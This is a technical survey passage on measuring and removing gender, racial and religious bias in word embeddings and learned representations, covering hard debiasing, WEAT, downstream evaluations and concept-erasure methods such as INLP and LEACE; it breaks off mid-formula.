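For a three-dimensional example, let the gender direction be g = (1, 0, 0), with nurse = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and receptionist = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Setting the first coordinate of "nurse" to zero gives (0, 0.8, 0), which rescales to the unit vector (0, 1, 0). "Receptionist" becomes (0, 0.8, 0.6) in the same way. The gender component of each word falls from 0.6 to 0.

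But their similarity falls only from 0.36 + 0.512 = 0.87 to 0.80, so β is about 8%. The two words also share the second coordinate, which the procedure does not change. If that coordinate reflects a clerical or caring setting that writers associate with women, the words remain close for a reason connected with gender. Later researchers tested whether programs could exploit such remaining associations.

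Now let she = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and he = (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Their average is (0.1, 0.7, 0), so ν = (0, 0.7, 0), and √(1 − 0.49) is about 0.71. The equalized vectors are (0.71, 0.7, 0) and (−0.71, 0.7, 0).

| Stage | Similarity of nurse to she | Similarity of nurse to he |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| After neutralizing nurse | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After equalizing she and he | 0.70 | 0.70 |

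Neutralizing alone leaves "nurse" closer to "he" than to "she", because the difference between "she" and "he" is (1.4, −0.2, 0), which is not quite parallel to g. After equalizing, the difference is parallel to g, and neutralized words are at right angles to g. Hard debiasing therefore guarantees that any neutralized word is equally close to both members of any equalized pair, but it doesn't guarantee this for other pairs.

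Equalizing makes "babysit" as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother", as intended, but it also erases differences that have nothing to do with stereotypes. For example, "grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", and "grandmother" has no such use.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove a stronger guarantee for a modified version. Word2vec and GloVe in effect compress a large table of how strongly words occur together. They call a word unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if its table entries for the two are equal. Suppose the compression loses nothing and each entry is proportional to the dot product of two word vectors. Making a word's vector orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" then gives it equal dot products with both, and therefore equal entries in the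 reconstructed table. The result is the same as training on text without that bias.

With several pairs, this guarantee requires removing every direction that the differences span and keeping the vectors' original lengths. Hard debiasing, as Bolukbasi and colleagues published it, meets neither condition because it removes only the first principal component of the differences and uses normalized vectors. Even with both changes, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs, since other pairs, such as "policewoman" and "policeman", may differ in another direction.

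### The soft variant

Soft debiasing replaces steps 3 and 4 with a compromise. Let the columns of W be all the word vectors, let those of N be the neutral ones, and let B be the gender direction. The method looks for a matrix T, which it then applies to every vector, that minimizes

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term penalizes changes in the similarity of any two words. The second penalizes whatever gender component the neutral words still have. Written in terms of TᵀT, the problem is convex, and some algebra shrinks its largest matrices from 400,000 rows and columns to 300. A very large λ has the same effect as neutralizing. Bolukbasi and colleagues used λ = 0.2.

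To see how weak that is, suppose that T can only multiply the gender component by a factor t. Let A be the sum of the squared gender components of all words and A_N the sum for neutral words. The best choice is then

t² = A² / (A² + λA_N).

In the four-word example, A = 1.72 and A_N = 0.72, so λ = 0.2 gives t = 0.98 and shrinks the gender components by only 2%. The first term grows with the number of word pairs and the second with the number of words, so in this simplified setting the same λ shrinks the components even less in a larger vocabulary.

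*Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) lets the user choose what share of the gender component to subtract.

### What debiasing changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 new analogies from the hard-debiased embedding and had workers rate them. The share judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, while the number judged appropriate stayed about the same. For "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". Soft debiasing reduced the stereotypes less.

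The paper counts an analogy as stereotyped if at least five of its ten raters rated it that way, but the ratings in its appendix give the reported 19% and 6% only if the minimum is six. With a minimum of five, the number of stereotyped analogies falls from 38 to 13, or from 25% to 9%, so the improvement is large with either minimum.

However, the procedure guarantees much of this improvement. After equalizing, "she" and "he" differ only along g, and two neutralized words don't differ along g at all, so their analogy score is zero and the generator cannot rank a pair like nurse–surgeon highly. Every analogy that the workers still judged stereotyped, such as hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer and maid–housekeeper, contains a word from the gender-specific list. The second round of ratings is therefore better evidence about that list than about how much gender remains in the neutral words.

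The embedding performed about as well as before on three standard benchmarks. Two of them, RG and WS, compare the similarity of word vectors with human judgments, and the third consists of analogy puzzles.

| Benchmark | Original embedding | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| WS | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

Debiasing all 3 million entries also left the scores nearly unchanged. This is plausible if most words have only a small gender component to remove, but it is weak evidence of how debiasing would affect a task in which gender matters.

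The evidence on indirect bias was a single example. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the occupations furthest toward "softball" on the line from "softball" to "football". Before debiasing, the top five were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterward they were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator. Most of the second list is more sensible, but "bookkeeper" only dropped from second to fourth. The paper gives "bookkeeper" as an example of a word that may be close to "softball" because of gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for indirect bias and describe the improvement as qualitative.

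Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, examined how many principal components a user should remove. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation between gendered pairs, and the first five for nearly 80%. Removing the first brought direct bias close to zero in word2vec, GloVe and fastText embeddings, as expected, since direct bias measures only a projection onto the gender direction. Removing more components hardly changed direct bias but moved the vectors further and replaced more of each word's nearest neighbors. A different measure, which compares words' average similarity to lists of male and female terms, rose and fell irregularly as more components were removed.

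### How analogy tests can mislead

The paper's title comes from the puzzle "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" The usual method computes programmer − man + woman and returns the word with the nearest vector. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that standard code never returns any of the three words in the question, so it cannot return "computer programmer" even if its vector is the nearest. They removed this restriction and repeated some well-known puzzles on the Google News embedding.

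| Puzzle | Answer with input words excluded | Answer with input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

The restriction also makes the embedding look better than it is. Without it, "man is to king as woman is to …" gives "king" instead of "queen", and accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. Bolukbasi and colleagues disclosed the restriction in an appendix, but people who repeat the analogy in the paper's title rarely mention it.

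Zhang and colleagues explain why the starting word is so often the closest match. The vectors for "man" and "woman" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so subtracting one and adding the other moves the starting point very little, and the program returns a word similar to the one it started from. For example, "Man is to apple as woman is to …" gives "apples". "Homemaker" and "computer programmer" have a similarity of 0.50, which is high for this embedding, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the famous answer to that similarity rather than to gender bias. Similarity could produce the answer, but it doesn't explain why "homemaker" ranked above all the other words that resemble "computer programmer".

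The criticism undermines the title analogy and the change from "nurse" to "physician". With "doctor" excluded, even an embedding with no gender bias would have to return a different word.

It applies less directly to the 150 generated analogies, since the generator received only "she" and "he" and chose the other two words. But the generator's formula gives two identical words a score of zero, so it could never produce "she is to doctor as he is to doctor". Nissim and colleagues also show that the output depends on the settings. For man, doctor and woman, the formula gives "midwife" with the original settings, "nurse" with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and "gynecologist" with 100,000 or more. So the count of 29 out of 150 is evidence that some stereotyped pairs line up with she–he, but it doesn't measure how biased the embedding is.

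The generator uses similarity only to select eligible word pairs, which it then ranks by the direction of their difference. Zhang and colleagues' further claim that it simply returns similar words therefore seems too strong.

This criticism doesn't affect the occupation ranking, the correlation with crowd ratings, the value of direct bias or the debiasing procedure, because none of them relies on analogies. Nissim and colleagues themselves stress that embeddings contain human biases and that these need attention.

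### Which words count as neutral

Bolukbasi and colleagues say that the choice of gender-specific words is partly subjective and should suit the application. They had web search in mind and treated a word as neutral when in doubt, so they counted clothing words as neutral even if the dictionary defines the garment as a man's. The word "nursing" is neutral when it means the profession but not when it means breastfeeding, and the embedding has only one vector for both senses. Their list of 218 gender-specific words includes "diva", "handyman", "housewife" and "feminism", which all keep their gender component.

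Overall accuracy overstates how reliably the classifier extends the list of gender-specific words. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time, but labeling every word neutral would be too, because only 218 of the 26,377 words are gender-specific. With the two classes weighted equally, its accuracy was 95%. Its F-score, which combines the share of flagged words that are gender-specific with the share of gender-specific words it flags, was 0.63 out of 1.

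Ethayarajh and colleagues found "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" on the extended list. They also report that "godfather" is missing, although it is among the 218 words that Bolukbasi and colleagues printed. They then used the extended list to debias an embedding trained on Wikipedia. Among strongly gendered analogies, only 16.5% of the appropriate ones remained after debiasing, compared with 80.0% of the biased ones. A biased analogy should remain only if at least one of its words was not neutralized, so the list exempted many words that should have been neutralized.

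They propose a rule that needs no list. It compares a word's component along a gender direction, from pairs such as man–woman, with its component along a bias direction, from pairs such as doctor–midwife. The rule removes the gender component only if the bias component is larger. Under this rule, 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones remained. The rule has an advantage in this test because it is built from biased analogies, but both methods remove gender in the same way, so the gap comes entirely from which words they change.

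Another option is to treat every word alike. *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) calls this linear projection, which makes all vectors orthogonal to the bias direction. Linear projection doesn't require deciding which words are neutral, but it makes words that differ only in gender identical. In the three-dimensional example, "she" and "he" would both become (0, 1, 0).

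Hard debiasing can also remove too much. It neutralizes "pregnant" because the word is not among the 218 gender-specific words. *OSCaR* (2020) objects that projection weakens the link between "pregnant" and words like "female" and "mother", which a program may need to work out whom a sentence refers to. A program that interprets medical notes needs the link, but one that ranks job applicants probably should not have it.

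### Race and religion

Bolukbasi and colleagues saw racial stereotypes in the same embedding. On a line from "minorities" to "whites", the occupations nearest "whites" included parliamentarian and lawyer, and those nearest "minorities" included butler and footballer. They left removing such biases to future work.

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended the method to more than two groups in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*. They replaced pairs with sets containing a word for each group, subtracted each set's average from its words, and took the leading principal components of what remained. They needed more than one direction because three words usually spread out over a plane around their average, and a single direction cannot fully describe how they differ. The neutralizing and equalizing steps then work as before. The method can measure the size of a word's bias component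 but not which group it favors, because a subspace for several religions has no equivalent of the female and male ends of a gender direction.

Manzini and colleagues trained embeddings on US Reddit posts and measured the average cosine distance between words for groups and words that should not be associated with them, such as "violent". A value of 1 means no similarity on average. Hard debiasing raised the distance from 0.89 to 0.93 for race and from 0.86 to 0.93 for religion. Soft debiasing raised it more for race (to 0.99) but less for religion (to 0.89). Soft debiasing also worked better than hard debiasing for gender, contrary to what Bolukbasi and colleagues had found with analogies.

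This measure can miss bias. If "violent" had a similarity of 0.3 to one religion and −0.3 to another, the average distance would be a perfect 1, although the embedding treats the two religions very differently. Manzini and colleagues also caution that their word lists, which they drew from US studies of stereotypes, may be subjective and may not apply to other countries.

The paper's analogies are even weaker evidence. According to Nissim and colleagues, Manzini and colleagues entered the query behind their title the wrong way round, and the embedding actually paired "caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police". Manzini and colleagues corrected the error and later chose new examples, but when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce one of these, the reported answer ranked 7,172nd on average. These problems affect the paper's illustrations of bias but do not affect its debiasing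 method.

### Languages with grammatical gender

Every Spanish noun is masculine or feminine, while few English words are gendered by grammar alone. For example, "agua" (water) is feminine, and a nurse is an "enfermero" or an "enfermera". McCurdy and Serbetci (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, found that grammatical gender affects word vectors in languages like Spanish more than stereotyped topics do. They suggest that reducing words to their dictionary forms before training may weaken both effects.

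Neutralizing the Spanish "enfermera" (female nurse) as if it were the English "nurse" would remove part of the word's meaning. In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019), Zhou, Shi and colleagues therefore separated grammatical gender from gender in meaning. They first found a gender direction from pairs such as "mujer" and "hombre" (woman and man), as in English. They then found a grammatical gender direction by training a classifier to separate about 3,000 masculine nouns from 3,000 feminine ones. The two directions overlapped, with a cosine of 0.39, so the researchers subtracted the grammatical part from the first direction to get a direction for gender in meaning.

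The method then removes the component along that direction from nouns for objects. Occupation nouns with masculine and feminine forms keep theirs, but the method shifts the two forms until they are equally far from the center. If "doctora" is at 0.5 on the female side and "doctor" is at 0.3 on the male side, both end up at 0.4.

The shift reduced the imbalance in Spanish from 3.69 to 0.31 on a measure of how unevenly the male and female forms of occupations lean. A low score is expected, because the shift makes the two forms symmetrical by design. Debiasing an English embedding first and then aligning the Spanish one to it only reduced the imbalance to 3.57.

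Translation is a more independent test. Zhou and colleagues tested the embeddings on analogies such as "good is to doctor as buena is to …", where the answer should be "doctora" because "buena" is feminine. They scored each analogy by the reciprocal of the correct word's rank, giving 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. The original embeddings averaged 0.69 for masculine forms and 0.21 for feminine ones. Combining the shift with debiased English vectors changed the averages to 0.64 and 0.35, which narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29 but made the masculine translations slightly worse.

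*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) studies the same separation in newer language models, which give a word a different vector in each sentence. Xiao and Li placed about 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for objects in plain template sentences and compared ways of finding the grammatical gender direction. Subtracting the average feminine vector from the average masculine one worked better than training a classifier. Template sentences also gave a cleaner direction than Wikipedia sentences, where a noun picks up associations from the topic.

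## Testing whether debiased word embeddings still carry gender

A hard-debiased embedding always passes a test that measures only the gender direction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for gender in the rest of the vector and found that a program could still separate neutral words that had originally leaned male from those that had leaned female.

They tested the hard-debiased Google News embedding and GN-GloVe. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained GN-GloVe from scratch in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* to collect gender in a single coordinate, the last one. GN-GloVe adds two terms to the usual GloVe training loss. One pushes words such as "waiter" and "waitress" apart in the last coordinate, and the other penalizes any gender component of neutral words in the remaining coordinates. Users who want a neutral embedding can then drop the last coordinate.

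### The tests and their results

Gonen and Goldberg compared each debiased embedding with an ordinary one. They labeled each word male or female by its projection onto the he − she direction in the ordinary embedding, and left out words that are gendered by definition.

1. **Clustering.** Take the 500 most male and 500 most female words. Let k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby vectors, split them into two clusters without seeing the labels. Count how many words land in the cluster that matches their label. Chance is 50%.
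2. **Classification.** Take the 2,500 most biased words of each gender. Train a support vector machine with an RBF kernel on 1,000 of them, and test it on the other 4,000.
3. **Neighbors.** For each word, find the share of its nearest neighbors that are labeled male. Correlate that share with the word's original projection.
4. **Occupations.** Repeat the neighbor test on a list of occupations.
5. **Association.** Test whether men's and women's first names still differ in their similarity to stereotyped words, such as words for careers and families.

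| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classification accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbor correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbor correlation, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Debiasing had some effect. Hard debiasing, for example, raised the classifier's error rate from under 2% to 11%. But the classifier was still right about 89% of the words, so the vectors almost certainly still carried gender information.

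The GN-GloVe results are harder to interpret because Gonen and Goldberg don't state whether they dropped the gender coordinate before the test. If they kept it, the classifier could have used the gender information that Zhao and colleagues deliberately stored there.

### How the association test works

The fifth check is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modeled it on a psychological test that measures how much faster people pair some concepts than others, and replaced reaction times with cosine similarity. For a word w and two sets of attribute words A and B, such as men's and women's names, the association is

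s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B.

The test sums s over one set of target words, such as math words, and subtracts the sum over an equally large set, such as arts words. Its effect size is the difference between the two sets' average values of s, divided by the standard deviation of s across all the target words.

A permutation test then estimates whether the difference could be a coincidence. It divides the target words into two sets of the original sizes in every possible way, and the p-value is the fraction of groupings that give a difference at least as large as the real one. For example, if "math" and "algebra" have associations of 0.10 and 0.06 with men's names, while "poetry" and "dance" have −0.04 and −0.08, the difference is 0.16 − (−0.12) = 0.28. There are six ways to divide four words into a first and a second pair, and only the real one gives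 a difference that large, so the p-value is 1/6. Four words can't give a lower p-value, so they are too few to rule out coincidence. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 groupings, and the p-value can be as low as 0.00008.

For longer lists, enumerating every grouping takes too long. *Supplementary Materials for: On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* describes a version that samples 99,999 random groupings when more than 100,000 are possible.

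In a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human association they tested. An effect size of 0.8 is conventionally considered large, and they measured 1.81 for men's and women's names with career and family words, 1.06 for gender with math and arts, and 1.24 for gender with science and arts.

Gonen and Goldberg repeated these three tests on the debiased embeddings, using first names throughout because debiasing already deals with words like "girl" and "brother". For the hard-debiased embedding, the p-values were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467, which correspond to 0, 2 and 601 of the 12,870 groupings. For GN-GloVe, they were 0.00008, 0.00031 and 0.0064. All six are below the usual threshold of 0.05, though the science result for hard debiasing is only just below it. Gonen and Goldberg give no effect sizes, so these results show that the associations survived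 but not how much they shrank.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that WEAT is flawed and tends to overestimate bias. One problem is that cosine similarity divides by vector length, which in word2vec and GloVe depends on how common the word is. Suppose "door" has length 1 and a dot product of 2 with both a male and a female word, whose lengths are 4 and 5. "Door" is unbiased by the definition in their theorem, but its cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so WEAT scores it as male-leaning. The words in pairs like "man" and "woman" are about equally common, so the problem is worse for looser lists such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

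They also show that a tester can choose words to get a desired result. "Door" scores as more male than "curtain" if the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female if they are "woman" and "man". With one word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference.

This second criticism seems less damaging to WEAT as people normally use it, with eight or more words per set. Ethayarajh and colleagues also get a p-value of 0 for "door" and "curtain" only because they count just the groupings that score higher than the real one. There are two groupings, so including ties would give 0.5.

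*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype is present but can't prove that one is absent, which also limits its use for checking debiased embeddings.

### Why so much gender remains

The similarity of two words splits into a part along the gender direction g and a part from everything else:

w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + w⊥·v⊥.

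Hard debiasing removes the product of two words' gender components from their similarity, and this product is usually tiny. The average occupation in the Google News embedding has a gender component of about 0.08, so the product for a typical pair is about 0.006. Even two words with components of 0.3 lose only 0.09 before rescaling. Most words therefore keep their old neighbors. "Nurse", for example, is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

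Such words are close partly because they appear alongside the same other words, which can give two words similar vectors even if they seldom appear together. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this is also why training can exaggerate gender. For 68 stereotyped words, the average strength of the gender association was 0.253 in Wikipedia's text and 0.450 in the word2vec embedding trained on it. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average barely changed.

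They still partly defend projection. Their guarantee covers only the chosen word pairs, so on this view the clusters are expected, and projection has done everything it was guaranteed to do. Gonen and Goldberg don't really dispute this. They say hard debiasing perfectly removes the gender direction, but they object to treating that direction as the whole of gender bias.

Some of what the tests recover may not be stereotype. The 1,000 words in the clustering test are the most extreme 4% of the vocabulary. The female side includes "breastfeeding", "bra" and "mums", and the male side includes "rookie" and "training_camp". An embedding trained on text without any sexism would probably still put "rookie" near "training_camp" and far from "bra", because the first two are about sport and the third is about clothing. High accuracy may therefore partly reflect topics. This is still a problem for an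 employer, because topics in a résumé can be proxies for sex.

### What happens in models built on debiased embeddings

Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could learn to mark down résumés containing some stereotypically female words, then generalize to other such words. They didn't build such a classifier, and their accuracy figures are for classifying words, not applicants. A model may also have access to gender information without using it.

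Zhao and colleagues had already tested debiased embeddings in one application, coreference resolution, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. They used WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", with versions that fit the stereotype and others that go against it. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the system's F-score was 76.2 on the stereotyped sentences and 46.0 on the others, a gap of 30.2 points. Hard debiasing reduced the gap to 15.7, and GN-GloVe reduced it to 20.5, or 16.1 without the gender coordinate. Performance on ordinary text fell by less than a point. Debiasing roughly halved the bias in this application, even though Gonen and Goldberg could still recover gender from embeddings made with the same methods.

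Hard debiasing made occupation classifiers more gender-biased in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained neural networks on the Bias in Bios biographies using ordinary GloVe vectors, hard-debiased vectors, and "strongly debiased" vectors, which treat every word as neutral and so give "she" and "he" the same vector. They also tried deleting explicit gender words from the text. In the table below, the gap is the difference between men's and women's true positive rates, averaged over the 28 occupations. The last column shows how often a second classifier correctly guessed a person's sex from the network's final representation.

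| Input | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) | Sex guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 9.1 | 86% |
| GloVe, gender words deleted | 80.4% | 7.0 | 68% |
| Hard-debiased | 80.7% | 11.9 | 88% |
| Strongly debiased | 81.7% | 6.9 | 66% |

Prost and colleagues think that hard debiasing made the gender signal clearer. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral. In the ordinary embedding, the gender components of these words vary a great deal and obscure those of words like "she". Hard debiasing removes the gender components of neutral words and keeps those of gendered words.

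Strong debiasing needs both of its steps. Projecting every word without equalizing the pairs left a gap of 10.3 points, larger than the gap with no debiasing, because "she" and "he" also differ in other directions. Equalizing without projecting left a gap of 8.0 points.

Occupation alone accounts for most of the 66% in the last row. Always guessing the more common sex would be right for 54% of these people. Guessing the more common sex in each person's occupation would be right for 63%, going by the published counts. Any representation that identifies nurses and surgeons well will therefore allow gender to be predicted with roughly that accuracy.

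The two applications probably differ because an occupation classifier can relearn the link between pronouns and occupations from its own training labels, as long as it can tell "she" from "he". In coreference, the harm comes from that link in the embedding, which hard debiasing removes. Prost and colleagues give a single figure per method with no margin of error, so the small difference between strong debiasing and deleting the gender words means little.

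### Whether embedding measures predict bias in applications

Testing an embedding is easier than testing the application built on it, but it can replace that test only if a low WEAT score reliably means a fairer application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* by deliberately making embeddings more and less biased. They either removed sentences from the training text or moved pairs of word vectors, such as those for "she" and "housekeeper", closer together or further apart. They then measured each embedding's WEAT score and the bias of systems built on it, for coreference in English and for hate-speech detection in English and Spanish.

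No relationship held across tasks, languages and embedding methods. The clearest relationship was a moderate positive correlation for coreference with word2vec, but it disappeared with fastText, another embedding method. The choice of method could also reverse the bias. Before any adjustment, hate-speech detectors built on fastText were 10 points more precise for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, while detectors built on word2vec were 4 points more precise for tweets aimed at women.

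They left out projection methods such as hard debiasing because they expected these to change WEAT scores without changing the application. Results from Zhao and colleagues and from Prost and colleagues suggest otherwise. Projection changed the application in both studies, though in opposite directions.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected a mismatch between the standard WEAT word lists, which cover things like math and the arts, and WinoBias, which is about occupations. When they took the words for WEAT from WinoBias, its correlation with bias in coreference was between 0.83 and 0.91 across 45 embeddings, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the standard lists. They also used matching words to alter the embeddings, so the high correlations apply when a developer changes and measures the same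 words that the application depends on.

Even then, coreference had an F-score gap of about 10 points when the WEAT score was zero. For hate speech, matching the words didn't help much, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, whereas WEAT measures words in isolation.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found the same sensitivity in language models. A measure of gender in a model's internal vectors correlated strongly with bias in an application when both came from the same dataset. When the researchers computed the measure on WinoBias instead, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in that bias.

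### Tests on newer models

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) applied Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test to occupations in a newer language model, in which a word's vector depends on the sentence. Most earlier debiasing methods did no better than the original embedding. The paper's own two methods reduced clustering accuracy to 60% and 57%, close to chance. First names probably carry the remaining gender information, according to the paper.

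Cosine similarity can also be a poor measure in these models. In GPT-2, random pairs of vectors have an average similarity of 0.997, because nearly all vectors point the same way. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) correct for this in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* by subtracting the average vector and rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They ran ten standard WEAT tests on seven models, and the correction changed whether the result was statistically significant in over 30% of cases. Some associations grew and others shrank, so earlier WEAT results for such models could overstate or understate the associations.

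In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) use the model's predictions instead of its vectors. They prompt a model with a word and measure how likely it is to continue with each word on a list, relative to the others. For 399 words, this measure correlated at 0.73 with the pleasantness ratings the same model gave when asked. That is a much stronger link to a model's output than earlier measures had shown, but most of the words had nothing to do with social groups, and rating a word is a very different task from choosing an applicant.

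Researchers still use WEAT, but more cautiously. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies WEAT to job postings but treats the result as indirect evidence, because the embedding models it measured were not the chat models whose recruitment behavior it studied.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) directly compared associations and decisions in eight current language models. The models first estimated the likely social status of people with various Chilean surnames, then scored fictional candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the names changed. Seven of the eight models clearly associated elite surnames with higher status than common ones, with a difference of 62 percentage points in Gemini 3.6 Flash. Yet for that model and four others, the effect of an elite surname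 on a candidate's score was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and none of the other three showed a clear, sizable advantage for elite surnames. The correlation between the strength of a model's association and the surname effect on its decisions was 0.20, but with only eight models this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real relationship.

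## Erasing an attribute from learned representations

Hard debiasing removes a direction derived from a few word pairs. Later methods, known as concept erasure, use labeled examples to find what to remove. They work on any vector that a model computes for a person, such as one that summarizes a résumé or an X-ray. X now stands for that vector.

### Training against an adversary

One approach trains several networks together. An encoder turns each résumé into a vector X, from which one classifier predicts the outcome Y and another, the adversary, predicts Z. The adversary adjusts its weights to reduce its own loss, L_Z. The encoder adjusts its weights to minimize

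L_Y − λL_Z,

where L_Y is the loss in predicting the outcome and λ sets how much erasure matters. In practice, a gradient-reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder, so whatever would help the adversary changes the encoder in the opposite direction.

Training against an ideal adversary would push X toward independence from Z. A real adversary is a single network partway through its training, and the encoder can make it fail by rearranging the information about Z instead of removing it. Elazar and Goldberg examined this in 2018 for demographic attributes in text. They showed, according to *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022), that adversarial training does not remove all the information about the attribute. A new classifier trained on the finished vectors can still recover the attribute.

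*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) shows how misleading a failed attack can be. The researchers trained an encoder to remove gender from vectors of online biographies, using a statistical penalty instead of an adversary. New neural networks could then predict gender only at chance level, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the information was still there before the reduction and the networks had failed to learn how to use it.

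### Removing one linear predictor at a time

In 2020, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which replaces the contest between networks with a loop.

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts Z from X. Let w be its weight vector, scaled to length one.
2. Replace every vector x with x − (x·w)w, which removes the component along w.
3. Fit a new classifier to the altered vectors. Stop if it does no better than always guessing the larger group. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new w.

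For example, suppose X contains a test score and a work-sample score, each measured relative to the overall average. Two men have the vectors (2, 1) and (0, −1), and two women have (0, 1) and (−2, −1). Men average two points more on the test, and both groups average zero on the work sample. Subtracting the work-sample score from the test score gives 1 for both men and −1 for both women, so the best linear classifier uses the direction (1, −1).

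Projecting out that direction gives (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) for the men and (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) for the women. The old classifier can no longer tell men from women, but men still average one point more than women on both scores, so a new classifier can predict gender better than chance. A second round removes the only remaining direction and leaves everyone at (0, 0).

Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so removing a few usually does much less damage. But the direction that best separates the groups is not always the direction in which their averages differ, so INLP may need many rounds to remove a difference that one well-chosen step could remove.

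### When no linear predictor can recover the attribute

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) start from linear guardedness. A representation X linearly guards an attribute Z if no linear predictor of Z, b + w·x, has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, which includes squared error and logistic loss but not the error rate. They prove that X linearly guards Z exactly when X has the same mean vector in every group defined by Z.

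To prove this for two groups, suppose first that their mean vectors are equal. By Jensen's inequality, a group's average loss under a convex loss is at least the loss at its average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its output at the group's mean vector, so it is the same for both groups. The predictor therefore does no better than a constant.

Now suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant under the logistic loss. If q is the share of women, the best constant gives everyone a probability q of being a woman. Since it is optimal, changing the weights slightly cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative of the expected loss with respect to w must be zero there. That derivative is

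E[(q − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z).

The covariance also equals q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean vectors of women and men. Linear guardedness, equal means and Cov(X, Z) = 0 are therefore equivalent.

This shows which linear maps can erase Z. If s = Cov(X, Z), then replacing x with Mx + b changes the covariance to Ms, so the map works exactly when Ms = 0. Many maps do this. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least on average:

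r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean and W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. Multiplying by W "whitens" the data, giving it variance 1 in every direction. Q projects onto the direction Ws, and W⁻¹ undoes the whitening. Belrose and colleagues show that the same map is best whether one measures the change by ordinary distance or any other distance that comes from an inner product.

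For two groups, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − (μ₁ − μ₀)(Ẑ(x) − q)/R²,

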